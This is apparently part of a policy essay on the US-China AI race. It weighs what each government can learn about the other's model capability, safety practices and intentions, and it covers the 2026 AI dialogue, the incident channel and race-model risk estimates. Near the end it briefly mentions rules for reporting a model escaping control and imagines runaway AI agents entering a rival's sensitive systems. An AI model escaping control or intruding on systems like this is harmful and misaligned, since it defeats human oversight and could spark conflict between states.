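Capability is the part of the race the two states can see best, because companies in both countries release their models. Many leading Chinese models are open, so American researchers can download and test them. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four months, between OpenAI's reasoning model and DeepSeek's, to 14 months.

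The lag between released models can be misleading. While Anthropic held Mythos back, the public record understated the American lead by up to four months. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, which lets them follow more quickly than they could lead. If American companies stopped releasing models, Chinese progress might slow, so a seven-month lag doesn't mean that China could overtake a halted American programme in seven months.

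According to Bessent, China's chip industry is years behind, while its AI models are months behind. An American official who looks at chips may feel safe, but one who looks at AI models may feel that the race is nearly level. In the 2013 race model with public information, a leader takes more care when it believes its rival is far behind, so two officials with the same information could recommend very different levels of safety.

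Classified programmes are harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that even tests of known systems are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs settled the debate over the missile gap because a missile needs a launch site. They can show the size of a data centre, but not what it is training or how well the training is going. The paper adds that a state might not know that a rival had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

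### What they can learn about safety and intentions

Each government knows much less about how carefully the other's developers work. Testing a downloaded model can show whether it will refuse a dangerous request, but not which tests its developer skipped or how the developer guards its internal systems. American companies publish some of this information about their own products, but a military laboratory in either country would publish nothing.

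Intentions are the hardest to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on" racing towards superintelligence and urges the United States not to provoke it. Many people in Washington assume that China is already racing. If the paper is right, their view resembles the missile gap, when the United States prepared for a contest that the Soviet Union had barely joined. But public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, since the Soviet Union hid its work on biological weapons for almost two decades. China's armed forces have clear aims for AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that they want to use it to make decisions faster than their opponents.

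The United States and China appear to know a fair amount about each other's capability but little about each other's conduct and intentions. In the models, this is less helpful for restraint than the reverse would be, because restraint depends on knowing whether a rival has stopped or would stop.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have begun to talk about these gaps. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments said they would hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

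The US and Chinese statements match closely except in what they call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The White House text calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it.

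Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that they had run out of time in September and left the details for November. Yuyuan Tantian expected the November talks to cover a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and a role for other countries. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

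It is unclear whether the November session took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both governments had confirmed the date as 27 November. On 24 November, the caption to a commentary in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date for the next exchange. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place or been postponed. They may have met without announcing it, since the Chinese commerce ministry disclosed the September dialogue only afterwards.

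Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so each would have to take the other's word.

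The incident channel also has gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would answer an alert or what would happen next. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines runaway AI agents from one country getting into the other's sensitive systems. He doubts that either government could currently convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

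If the channel works, each state will learn about accidents, but not how capable its rival is or whether the rival has slowed down, so the channel adds little to the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh study. It could still lower a government's enmity on the 2013 scale, because hearing about a rival's near miss may make the government fear a disaster more. But each state has a reason to hide its worst accidents, as the Soviet authorities did at Sverdlovsk.

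An agreement to limit AI itself looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that anything like an arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was willing to talk because the president was confident that the United States was ahead. This fits the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which a leader accepts a pause at a lower level of fear of disaster than a laggard does. It also means that a surprising Chinese release could end the talks by weakening Trump's confidence.

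### How far "high enmity and poor intelligence" fits

The first half of the description is too strong for 2026. The two governments are serious rivals, but they trade, license chips and hold regular military talks, and both say they fear some of the same accidents. The next table applies the 2013 formulas for two states to the range of enmity suggested above, and to an enmity of 1 for comparison.

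| Enmity | μ = 1, private information | μ = 1, public information | μ = 2, private information | μ = 2, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 42% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 56% | 26% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 42% |

Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk by 11 to 25 percentage points. At μ = 1, it also makes the risk depend on the states' information. When enmity is 0.3 and μ = 1, however, the gap between the private and public columns comes partly from the 2013 model's odd behaviour at low enmity.

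"Poor intelligence" fits classified work, safety effort and intentions, about which a state can be badly mistaken for years without finding out, but not released models, where the two states know roughly what two companies would know about each other. The description would fit better if the governments took over AI development and classified it, as the 2024 proposal for a new Manhattan Project implies. Chinese and American researchers would then lose the released models that now give each side its best view of the other.
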